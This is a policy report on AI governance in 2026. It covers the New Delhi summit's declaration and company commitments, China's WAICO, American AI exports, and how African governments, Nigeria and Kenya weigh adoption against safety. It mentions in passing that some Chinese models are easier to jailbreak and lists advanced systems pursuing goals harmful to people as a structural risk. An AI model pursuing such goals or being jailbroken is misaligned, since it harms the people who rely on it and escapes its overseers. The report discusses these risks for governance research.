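Published counts of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers range from 86 to 94. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92, made up of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Most of the lower counts were published earlier. On 21 February, for example, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88. Singh and colleagues give the highest count because they include the European Union and the fund twice.

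The list of signatories is less representative of developing countries than its length suggests. It includes all 27 members of the European Union but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. Nigeria joined the Bletchley declaration but not this one, and South Africa and Pakistan did not sign either. A missing name is weak evidence of disagreement, because a government may have sent nobody with authority to sign. Still, the declaration should not be treated as Africa's position on AI.

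### What the two declarations contain

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns | No mention of frontier models; understanding "potential security aspects" remains important |
| Developers' duties | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and encouragement to be open about dangerous capabilities | Recognition of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions |
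| Access | A general hope that AI will benefit everyone | Affordable connectivity and AI resources, so that all countries can develop and use AI |
| Capacity | Support for policies that help developing countries build AI capacity | Training for workers and officials, research partnerships, and shared tools and examples |

Neither declaration is legally binding. But at Bletchley Park governments agreed who was responsible for making frontier models safe, while in New Delhi they assigned developers no responsibility. The New Delhi declaration covers skills, infrastructure and public services in much more detail than the Bletchley declaration, which has only a few lines on them.

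The declaration's wording is also weaker than its long list of endorsers might suggest. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and for most of the summit's projects, including the charter on diffusion, the endorsers "take note", a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without approving it. A government could therefore endorse the declaration without taking any part in the charter.

The more serious omission, given June's shutdown of Fable 5, is that neither the New Delhi text nor the Bletchley text covers what should happen when a developer or government withholds a model because it is dangerous. The New Delhi text deals with access as a matter of cost and infrastructure, while the Bletchley text deals with dangerous capabilities.

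### A charter and two commons

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework that aims to promote access to basic AI resources (including computing power, datasets and open-source models), support locally relevant innovation and strengthen resilient AI "ecosystems". Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations that endorsed it, a little over a quarter as many as endorsed the declaration.

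Neither their assessment nor the declaration identifies a fund, a stock of computing power or a permanent staff behind the charter. A country without chips can cite the charter's principle in negotiations, but it still has to obtain the chips. The large sums announced at the summit were separate from the charter. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them for data centres and other AI infrastructure in India by the mid-2030s. This may well help Indian firms, but the charter doesn't oblige anyone to share the computers with countries such as Malawi.

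The Global AI Impact Commons, which is more concrete, is an online collection of AI projects that have produced measurable benefits. It opened with more than 80 examples from over 30 countries. Each entry uses a standard format to list the project's results, its partners, and the money, technology and staff it needed. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, a working group co-chaired by the Netherlands and Indonesia produced the collection. The think tank Carnegie India, where Singh and colleagues work, contributed to it.

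A buyer would need information about staff and money to learn from a case like Penda's, where so much depended on coaching. But the listed results need care, because an entry that reported only that Penda's clinicians wrote better notes would make the tool look better than it is.

One of Singh and colleagues' examples is Adalat AI, which makes courtroom software that Indian courts use and some African countries are now piloting. Singh and colleagues think it transfers easily because the countries share a common-law tradition and the system needs only modest resources. Similar legal procedures should help, but if a court uses the software to transcribe testimony, somebody still has to test it in the languages that witnesses speak.

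Singh and colleagues also suggest adding projects that failed. An official considering software to match welfare records would learn more from Telangana's case of Syed Ali and the car he never owned than from another account of money saved. Few governments will volunteer such embarrassing cases, so auditors, journalists and charities would need to be able to submit them.

The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tools, tests and guidance for making AI systems trustworthy. It came out of the summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues describe the group's proposal as an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI in developing countries. The declaration changed the heading to "Secure and Trusted AI" and dropped "Safety" from the project's name, although the project's purpose seems to have stayed much the same.

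To help fill the Trusted AI Commons, the OECD invited people to submit open-source tools by 31 March, almost six weeks after the declaration. Its partners included Britain's AISI, the French developer Mistral AI and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The OECD promised to add the chosen tools to its existing catalogue, so they should remain available even if the Commons never gets a budget. The arrangement also links the two tracks in a small way, because AISI, which was set up to study frontier models, is helping to supply tests to countries that import them.

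Free tools will not be enough by themselves, given how much the automated grader missed in the institutes' joint exercise. A regulator with nobody to check such a tool's results could easily approve an unsafe system, and do so more confidently than without the tool.

The summit has mostly produced documents. IndiaAI's official list, *Key Outcomes*, has twelve titles, most of them principles, frameworks and statements. The only title that contains the word "safety" concerns children. People can already use the Impact Commons, but at the end of April Singh and colleagues warned that it would need a permanent institution, stable funding and continuous checking of entries to avoid becoming an unreliable archive.

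### What the companies promised

AI companies made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues report thirteen signatories. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. None of the eleven is Chinese, which limits how much the commitments can do in Africa, where DeepSeek is unusually popular.

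Under the first commitment, the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes the aim as better evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. Among the signatories, Microsoft had already published estimates of adoption by country, and Anthropic had been reporting on how people use Claude at work. The commitment would add most to these efforts if companies reported the same things in the same way. Kenya's health ministry, for instance, could then see how often people ask for medical advice in Kiswahili and decide what to test first.

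Like Microsoft's adoption figures, though, such data would miss people who never chose to use AI, such as Telangana's ration claimants.

The second commitment is to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy. They describe it as a clear but nonbinding requirement. "Clear" seems generous, because the commitment, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, covers "efforts to ensure effectiveness" across languages, and companies keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

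Testing whether a model is effective also doesn't show that it is safe. A company could honour this wording by checking that its model gives good farming advice in Telugu, yet skip the tests that matter most to a frontier safety institute, such as whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack in Telugu.

The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but outsiders could easily check one part of them, whether each company had published a safety framework. California has since legally required large frontier developers to publish one. The New Delhi commitments could develop the same way if each company named the languages it tests, published separate scores for useful answers and for refusals, and repeated the tests with each new model.

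### American exports and "sovereign" AI

Many governments came to New Delhi wanting "sovereign" AI, meaning AI they can control without depending on a foreign government or company. The American delegation offered to sell them such AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a speech in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, presented American technology as the way for partners to gain "strategic autonomy."

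Under the American AI Exports Program, a partner country would build its own systems on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data within its borders. The administration planned to include the partner's leading AI firms in the export packages. It also proposed loans or other financing through several American agencies, and a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps to help countries use the technology. For a government with little money and few engineers, this offer was more substantial than anything in the charter.

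The charter was less convincing as an offer of autonomy. Keeping data in the country protects it from some foreign demands, but a ministry that stores every record domestically can still lose access to the model that processes them. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, consider full sovereignty out of reach for most countries. They recommended that governments map what they depend on, use several suppliers, and insist on common standards and contract terms that make it easier to switch. June's shutdown supports that advice.

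Kratsios also said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", yet his government endorsed the declaration. Brookings tentatively interprets the endorsement as a sign that the administration is open to voluntary cooperation, though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right and fits the export programme. A voluntary declaration did not bind Washington and left it free to negotiate the terms that matter, such as prices, loans and access to models, with one country at a time. India can bargain reasonably well in such negotiations, but The Gambia, which also endorsed the declaration, probably cannot.

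India has moved closer to the United States. During the summit it joined an American-led technology group that already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described this as a sign of warmer relations. In November, five months after the order that cut off its users, India joined another American-led pact, on AI infrastructure and supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026).

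### A corrected agenda or an abandoned one

Supporters see the New Delhi summit as overdue. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National published an editorial titled *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026). India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke in more measured terms of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", as quoted in DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Singh and colleagues think later hosts will find it difficult to return to an agenda defined by frontier developers.

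Testing AI in neglected languages had been a concern of researchers and a few safety institutes, and in New Delhi some of the largest developers also endorsed it. Brookings calls the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and it is hard to say whether that agenda will lead to anything.

Critics who think voluntary texts change little can cite India, the summit's host. India signed the summit's voluntary principles on efficient AI, which encourage countries to measure how much energy and water AI uses. Yet, as Singh and colleagues explain, a developer can build a data centre in India without a comprehensive environmental assessment, and most of the country's data centres are in cities that are very short of water. The national guidelines on data centres' energy use are only advisory. Fortune reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California,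 Berkeley, hopes countries will move on to binding agreements.

The other criticism is that the summit dropped frontier risk just as models were becoming more dangerous. Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, disputes this in a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, Carnegie India's parent organisation. He is defending his own work, but independent evidence supports him. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, and several organisations held sessions on testing. *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports so much talk of cooperation and shared tools that the event seemed almost like a return to the first summit.

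At the summit's safety track, ministers from developing countries asked for collective action on AI safety, and research groups launched their own network for multilingual testing. This also undermines the idea that rich countries want safety while poor ones want development. Countries that are poorly defended against AI misuse have a lot to lose from it, so their interest in safety is unsurprising.

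None of this got into the declaration. People in New Delhi discussed frontier safety at length, but their governments agreed on almost nothing about it. The earlier commitments from Bletchley Park and Seoul remained in place. Although the summit was devoted to diffusion, it left out restrictions on access, which became one of the year's main obstacles to diffusion.

India's government has not decided to leave frontier safety to others. In September, when world leaders at the United Nations called for stronger oversight of frontier models, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked for greater inclusion of the Global South, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026).

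Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Singh and colleagues suggest that it open talks on an international institution, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently for the whole world. Countries without a safety institute would gain the most, since they could get results for their own languages and uses without each paying for a laboratory. The institution would need developers' permission to examine their models and, in some cases, the US government's consent. It would also need reliable funding. CERN's member states must contribute to its budget every year, but no government accepted that kind of obligation in New Delhi.

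## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, five months after the New Delhi summit, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed WAICO, will host it, and presents it mainly as a way to spread AI to developing countries. It is supposed to have a staff and a budget, while the New Delhi charter came with no visible sign of either. Of the bodies governments have set up so far, WAICO is the closest to a separate institution for AI diffusion.

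### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI led by the United States on 21 March and another led by China on 1 July. Neither is binding. The American resolution is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and the Chinese one is about capacity-building, so judging by their titles, they look like the start of separate agendas.

The operative clauses, in which the Assembly asks governments to do something, overlap much more than the titles do. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American text calls on governments to protect human rights at every stage from an AI system's design to its use, and not to deploy systems that put those rights at undue risk. Telangana's welfare software would be a good test of that clause. But the American text also calls for international cooperation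 to help developing countries get AI technology and build digital literacy. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), by two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise describes the American text as linking AI governance to the digital divide and capacity-building.

The Chinese resolution therefore mostly expands on one part of the American one. It calls for cooperation between rich and poor countries, among poor countries, and in "triangular" arrangements, where a richer country or an international body supports a project between poorer ones. Governments could support both resolutions, and both passed unanimously. The American one had more than 120 co-sponsors and the Chinese one had more than 140.

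Washington and Beijing differed more in their later actions. By 2026 the United States was offering export packages country by country and rejecting global governance of AI, while China was setting up an organisation focused on capacity-building.

### What the countries signed

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the agreement was ready for signature less than a year later. The 29 founders include 13 countries in Asia (among them China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan) and 10 in Africa (among them Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa). The others are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia.

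The figure of 29 was out of date within about two weeks. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, the number in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's population, but adding up national populations gives about 40%, with China accounting for more than a third of that. The 37 do not include India, Nigeria or any member of the European Union.

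Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the founding agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and any state may apply to join. A Council of all the members will make decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out.

The Council is meant to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With the 29 founders, at least 20 members must attend and, if only 20 attend and all vote, 14 must be in favour. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) With 37 members, the figures rise to 25 and 17. China has no veto under this rule and could, in theory, be outvoted.

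However, the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with three members. Two members would then be enough to hold a meeting. Magliveras warns that a single member could pass a decision, although this could happen only if the other member present abstained. The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but its earliest rules might come from a few governments, very likely including China.

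Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency for international mail, with allowance for what poorer countries can afford. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects, and it may accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help fund the body that coordinates standards for its products, and the Council would have to decide whether that counted as distortion.

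### Safety in the mandate

The founding agreement covers safety as well as capacity. One of its four purposes is to jointly address AI's risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes the aim as developing AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". This fits China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which calls for equal weight on development and *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both safety and security. The Government of China's *Contribution by China* (2025) reproduces the initiative for a United Nations commission.

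Safety is much less prominent in WAICO's first planned work. SESEC lists three priorities: building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. None of these requires testing models. The agreement lets the Council set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could create a testing group without a new treaty, but in early August WAICO was still settling its leadership.

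The conference that followed the signing produced an action plan on cooperation and development and another on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Because the plans came from the conference, counting them as WAICO's work would be generous.

### Training, models and very little computing power

President Xi Jinping made the most specific promises at the same conference. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, which is unlikely to favour an organisation that includes Russia, lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and help for 30 countries with the MAZU weather-warning system. China would also set up cooperation centres with regional groups. If only the other 36 signatories shared the training places, each would get about 28 a year. That could staff a small testing team in Lomé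 or Maseru, if the training covered testing, but it would make little difference to a country the size of Indonesia.

These are China's own programmes, and it could have run them without WAICO. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), thinks that on present evidence WAICO mostly groups together projects China already runs with individual countries (*China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, CEIAS, 2026). That could still be useful if it let a small country compare China's offer with those made to its neighbours before accepting.

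China has also promised to "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, just before the conference. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that it ranked third on an index of model performance, behind two Claude models, and costs much less to run than the leading American models.

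Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few organisations in developing countries could run it. Even compressed to half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the model would need more memory to answer questions. Mills cites an estimate by Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technology, that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI, so one copy of Kimi K3 could occupy about 2% of them.

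Most African users would therefore have to choose a smaller model or reach this one through somebody else's data centre, whose owner could cut them off. A shared pool of chips would help, but Magliveras does not list one among WAICO's functions. The supply-and-demand platform might help members find chips to rent.

### Why countries joined

The Chinese government presents WAICO as a response to requests from developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called it a major move "to answer the call of the Global South". Developing Telecoms quotes him as also promising to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI" and saying that governing AI should not be a "solo performance by one country". A month earlier, the government had described the plan as a step "to practice multilateralism", according to the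 Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

Members' public reasons for joining are less specific. Ethiopia's innovation ministry said joining reflected its commitment to AI and would strengthen its partnerships abroad, according to Addamah (2026), in *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, welcomed rules that would take account of countries still building their digital capacity. None of the three named a service that member countries expect to receive.

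Governments may have had reasons for joining that they did not announce. Joining costs little until the first contribution is due, and members can leave with a year's notice. WAICO also sets no conditions about a country's values or system of government, which will appeal to Myanmar or Belarus but also to democracies, such as Brazil, that dislike adopting EU rules. Blablová suggests that China might also look like the more predictable supplier after Washington's sudden changes of policy on Anthropic's models. Pakistan's foreign minister signed the WAICO agreement about two weeks after the controls on Fable 5 ended, and in September he warned the Security Council about gatekeeping.

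### Two suppliers with different terms

The United States and China are competing for the same customers with different offers. American companies mostly sell access to closed models, and the US government's export programme adds chips, cloud services and loans. Chinese companies give away the weights of many of their best models. Chatham House reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads, though one user can account for many of them. However, the American chipmaker Nvidia also publishes open-weight models.

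Funding partly explains the difference. Cai and Guan cite Stanford University figures showing that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. The comparison leaves out state spending, which matters more in China, but it suggests why Chinese firms would rather compete on price than on the scale of their data centres.

Developers might start charging for models that are now free. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can download. Chinese developers could lead the world technically and still lack the money to continue. A health ministry that builds its services around their models has to consider what it would do if the next version were not free.

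China can also restrict supply for political reasons. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download their models' weights. Such a limit would do less immediate damage than the American order of June did, because existing copies would keep working, but their users would get no newer versions. China looks like the steadier supplier mainly because it has not yet imposed such a limit.

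Cai and Guan, whose report came out at the Shanghai conference, recommend contract clauses that prevent buyers from getting locked in to one supplier. WAICO could write a standard clause covering notice periods, data in portable formats and the right to keep a tested version. The clause would protect Togo, which has little bargaining power, and would work equally well in American contracts.

### Who checks what China supplies

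Blablová also points to studies showing that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. WAICO could spread weak safeguards if it promotes such models without testing them. She acknowledges that it could instead make widely used models safer by pushing developers towards stricter tests.

WAICO has one advantage over other proposed diffusion bodies, which would have no power over developers. China's government sits on WAICO's Council and can give orders to Chinese developers. If the Tanzanian government found that Kimi K3 gave dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili, it would at least have a regular meeting where it could raise the problem with a government able to act.

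Beijing might not act, because China is the main supplier as well as the host and so has a commercial and diplomatic interest in avoiding embarrassing results. A small country that hopes for training places may not want to publish them either. Members could reduce that pressure by agreeing that the supply platform will list only models with independent test scores in the languages of the countries they are offered to. A group of African and Asian members could propose this rule. China has no veto, so if it opposed the rule, it would have to argue against it openly or find enough votes to block it.

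Critics also worry about what officials will learn. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that an institution gains influence by training officials and setting technical standards as well as by proclaiming principles. Chatham House makes the related point that the human control of AI Xi calls for effectively means, in China, control by Communist Party bodies. Officials who train in Shanghai might learn to audit a welfare algorithm or to censor a chatbot, and the published plans don't specify how much of either the courses will teach.

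### Beside the United Nations, and beside other standards

WAICO stands outside the United Nations system (Caixin Global, 2026) and began days after the United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance. Yet the agreement commits WAICO to support the United Nations process, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Every WAICO signatory already belongs to the United Nations, so the two organisations will probably compete less for members than for money and the time of a few officials. Lesotho, for example, does not have separate teams of AI diplomats to send to Geneva and Shanghai.

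Magliveras expects WAICO's influence to grow because the United Nations (UN) is not drafting binding rules on AI. He argues that UN bodies could hardly ignore such rules if WAICO produced them. That is possible, but it assumes that 37 governments as different as Brazil's and Iran's can agree on rules strict enough to be worth copying.

Technical standards are a more immediate source of division, and aligning them is one of WAICO's functions. In June 2026, a month before the signing, the standards bodies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada agreed to work together on the definitions and test methods that come before formal AI standards, according to The Korea Times (2026). None of those five countries has signed the WAICO agreement. If the two groups define a safe answer differently, a model could pass one group's test and fail the other's, and a ministry comparing a Chinese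 model with an American one would have no common score to use.

All five also belong to the network of institutes that ran the joint test in ten languages. Kenya does too, and it is the only country in both that network and WAICO. Its institute has already graded Kiswahili answers from a French model and an American one. It could give the same prompts to Kimi K3 and Qwen and send the results to both groups, so they would have at least one set of scores in common.

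## How African governments weigh adoption against safety

Kenya has no dedicated AI law, and its 2026/27 budget has no line for its national AI strategy. It is still further along than the great majority of African countries, which have no AI strategy. Governments in this position have few officials and little money to spare for AI, so whether they should govern diffusion separately from frontier safety depends partly on who would do the work.

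### What governments write and what they say

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied how African governments present AI's promise and risks. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of the African Union and thirteen countries (their introduction says twelve).

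Each strategy was rated on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. All thirteen national strategies got the top rating for development. Nigeria's, for example, links AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy. Their attention to safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | National strategies | Speeches and statements |
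|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Of the nine governments in both columns, four (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) have a lower rating for their statements than for their strategies, and only South Africa has a higher one. The statements may be the better guide to priorities, because ministers choose what to put in a speech, whereas readers expect a national strategy to have a chapter on ethics. In 2026, for example, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

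Iluobe and Selvan divide safety concerns into proximate and structural ones. Proximate concerns are near-term harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and cybercrime. In Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. Structural concerns develop more slowly, and no country can deal with them alone. They include a few states or companies gaining too much power through AI, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. African governments talked overwhelmingly about proximate concerns.

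African governments do not necessarily ignore frontier risks. The paper classes cybercrime as a proximate risk, although a more capable model can make it much worse. Help with building biological weapons, a central worry of frontier safety rules, is on neither list. The paper also treats dependence on foreign technology as a neglected structural risk, yet it notes that Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems. Some governments may be discussing structural risks without calling them safety issues.

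The ratings are rough. Each country gets one rating per theme, with no counts from individual speeches and no test of whether a second reader would agree. Thirteen of the fourteen strategies were rated "substantive" for institutional detail, so that measure hardly separates them. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that strategies often promise more than governments can deliver. Their method can show what governments want people to hear, but not what they enforce. It also cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "largely artificial", which would take evidence on how rules have affected adoption.

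One explanation for the pattern is that safety is a luxury that poor governments will fund once they have met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan object that election disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already happening. That is a good reason to work on proximate harms, but governments already discuss those. For structural risks, Iluobe and Selvan rely more on lock-in, the idea that today's choices of infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse. The sudden shutdown of Fable 5 gives this argument some support, because a government that has built its services around one supplier cannot easily switch to another on the day the supply stops.

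### What Nigerian lawyers thought would work

Nigeria's strategy got a high rating for safety partly because it has a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks. But it imposes no binding duties and sets no compliance deadlines, according to an assessment cited in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić, 2026).

Okoro and colleagues asked Nigerian lawyers what risks they saw in AI, whether institutions were ready to regulate it, and which kinds of governance they considered suitable. In 2024 the researchers posted an online questionnaire in a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers, and 27 answered. They also held a discussion with seven lawyers from finance, insurance, financial technology and multinational companies.

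The lawyers worried about biased systems, leaks of personal data, job losses and weak enforcement. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand," one said. Another worked for a financial technology company that depended heavily on AI but had no formal policy on it. A third said her multinational employer had adopted its parent company's policy without adapting it to Nigeria.

The participants agreed that copying foreign rules without adapting them would not work. Their suggestions included a comprehensive law covering data protection, ethics and liability, as well as human oversight of important decisions and compulsory transparency reports. They also supported regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms test products under supervision. One participant wanted companies to adopt AI in phases, starting with less critical work before using it to price insurance or settle claims.

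Phasing looks like the most workable of these ideas because it doesn't need a new agency. An insurance regulator could let insurers use AI to answer customers' questions now but require tests on Nigerian cases before they use it to settle claims. Transparency reports would need officials who can interpret them, and the lawyers doubted that regulators had the knowledge. Still, existing regulators can sometimes act without an AI law. In 2024 Nigeria's data protection agency fined a major bank hundreds of thousands of dollars for privacy violations.

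The study relied on a small number of volunteers, mostly from corporate and urban practice, so it cannot show how common these views are among Nigerian lawyers, let alone Nigerians in general. It is more useful for explaining why experienced advisers expect some rules to fail. The research questions also didn't distinguish frontier models from other AI, so the lawyers' support for local rules does not imply support for a governance model separate from frontier safety rules.

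### Readiness in 24 countries

A broader comparison comes from the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led its assessment of how prepared 24 countries are for frontier risks. Contributors came from universities and safety groups in several countries, and from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. The assessors looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no points, which they grouped into 22 indicators under six dimensions:

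1. Institutions and organisation, including laws, regulators, funding and standards.
2. Technical safety and evaluation, including research, test sets and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).
3. Verification and compliance, including disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks.
4. Risk monitoring, early warning and response.
5. Accountability and "ecosystem governance", which covers responsibility for AI agents, open models and supply chains.
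6. International coordination and capacity-building.

Each indicator got a grade of S (the best), A, B, C or D. An S or A meant that a country had "relatively stable arrangements".

| Income group | Countries assessed | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | Readiest overall, with stronger rules, safety research, testing and compliance |
| Upper-middle | 8 | Progress on institutions and monitoring; weaker on accountability, coordination and capacity-building |
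| Lower-middle and low | 3 | About as ready overall as the upper-middle group; weakest on technical testing and accountability |

Some rich countries were not well prepared. Of all 24 countries, only about a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and fewer than 40% had them for red teaming and safety audits.

The bottom row is much less informative than it looks. It covers Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and India has a far larger technology industry than most countries at its income level. Each percentage in the row comes from only 9 to 12 grades, so changing one grade moves it by 8 to 11 percentage points. Kenya and Nigeria are not in the sample, and Qiao and colleagues warn against applying the results to countries outside it.

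The scoring also favours governments that write new AI rules, because general data protection and cybersecurity laws don't count. Action against a specific AI product can count, so a country that relies on its privacy law to control automated lending could look unprepared until its regulator brings a case. The assessment can show which AI-specific arrangements a government has made public, but not whether they work better than older laws.

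### Kenya's bill and draft policy

Kenyan politicians and officials proposed two different plans for governing AI in 2026. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored an Artificial Intelligence Bill, published on 19 February. The news site iAfrica notes that less than two weeks earlier, the High Court had issued an order in response to a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. The ICT ministry published a draft policy in July.

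The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes a proposed Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner that would audit systems, investigate complaints, run sandboxes and keep a public register of high-risk AI. The office would also teach the public about AI and promote fair access to computing infrastructure, so the Bill comes close to a single regime for safety and diffusion. Funding would come from the National Assembly, grants and donations, and the office's own income, but the digest gives no budget or staff numbers.

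The Bill would treat AI as high-risk if it is used in critical sectors such as healthcare, farming, finance or public administration. Penda's clinical assistant and a phone line that advises farmers on crop disease would probably both qualify. Providers and deployers would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before launch. Those who skipped the risk assessment could face a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. The digest lists no separate duties for developers of frontier models, so local firms and clinics would bear much of the burden.

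Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that the Senate's technology committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill. The full Senate did not make this decision. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that committee members feared the penalties and compliance rules would drive out local developers, many of them start-ups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins.

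The senators' fear resembles LaForge's warning about heavy rules in countries still trying to adopt AI. AI use in Kenya is indeed low. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office* cites a Microsoft estimate from January that 8.1% of Kenyans used AI, compared with Microsoft's average of 14.1% for the Global South in late 2025. But the committee objected mainly to the penalties and the paperwork, and the Senate could reduce both and still create a regulator.

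The ministry's draft policy also covers both adoption and safety, but divides the work among more bodies. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback* describes plans for shared computing power, data in Kiswahili and other Kenyan languages, and AI for farming and rural diagnosis. A National AI Council and a steering committee would coordinate the work. A new Kenya AI Safety Institute would test models and track incidents, and would presumably become the permanent body responsible for the country's existing part in joint testing.

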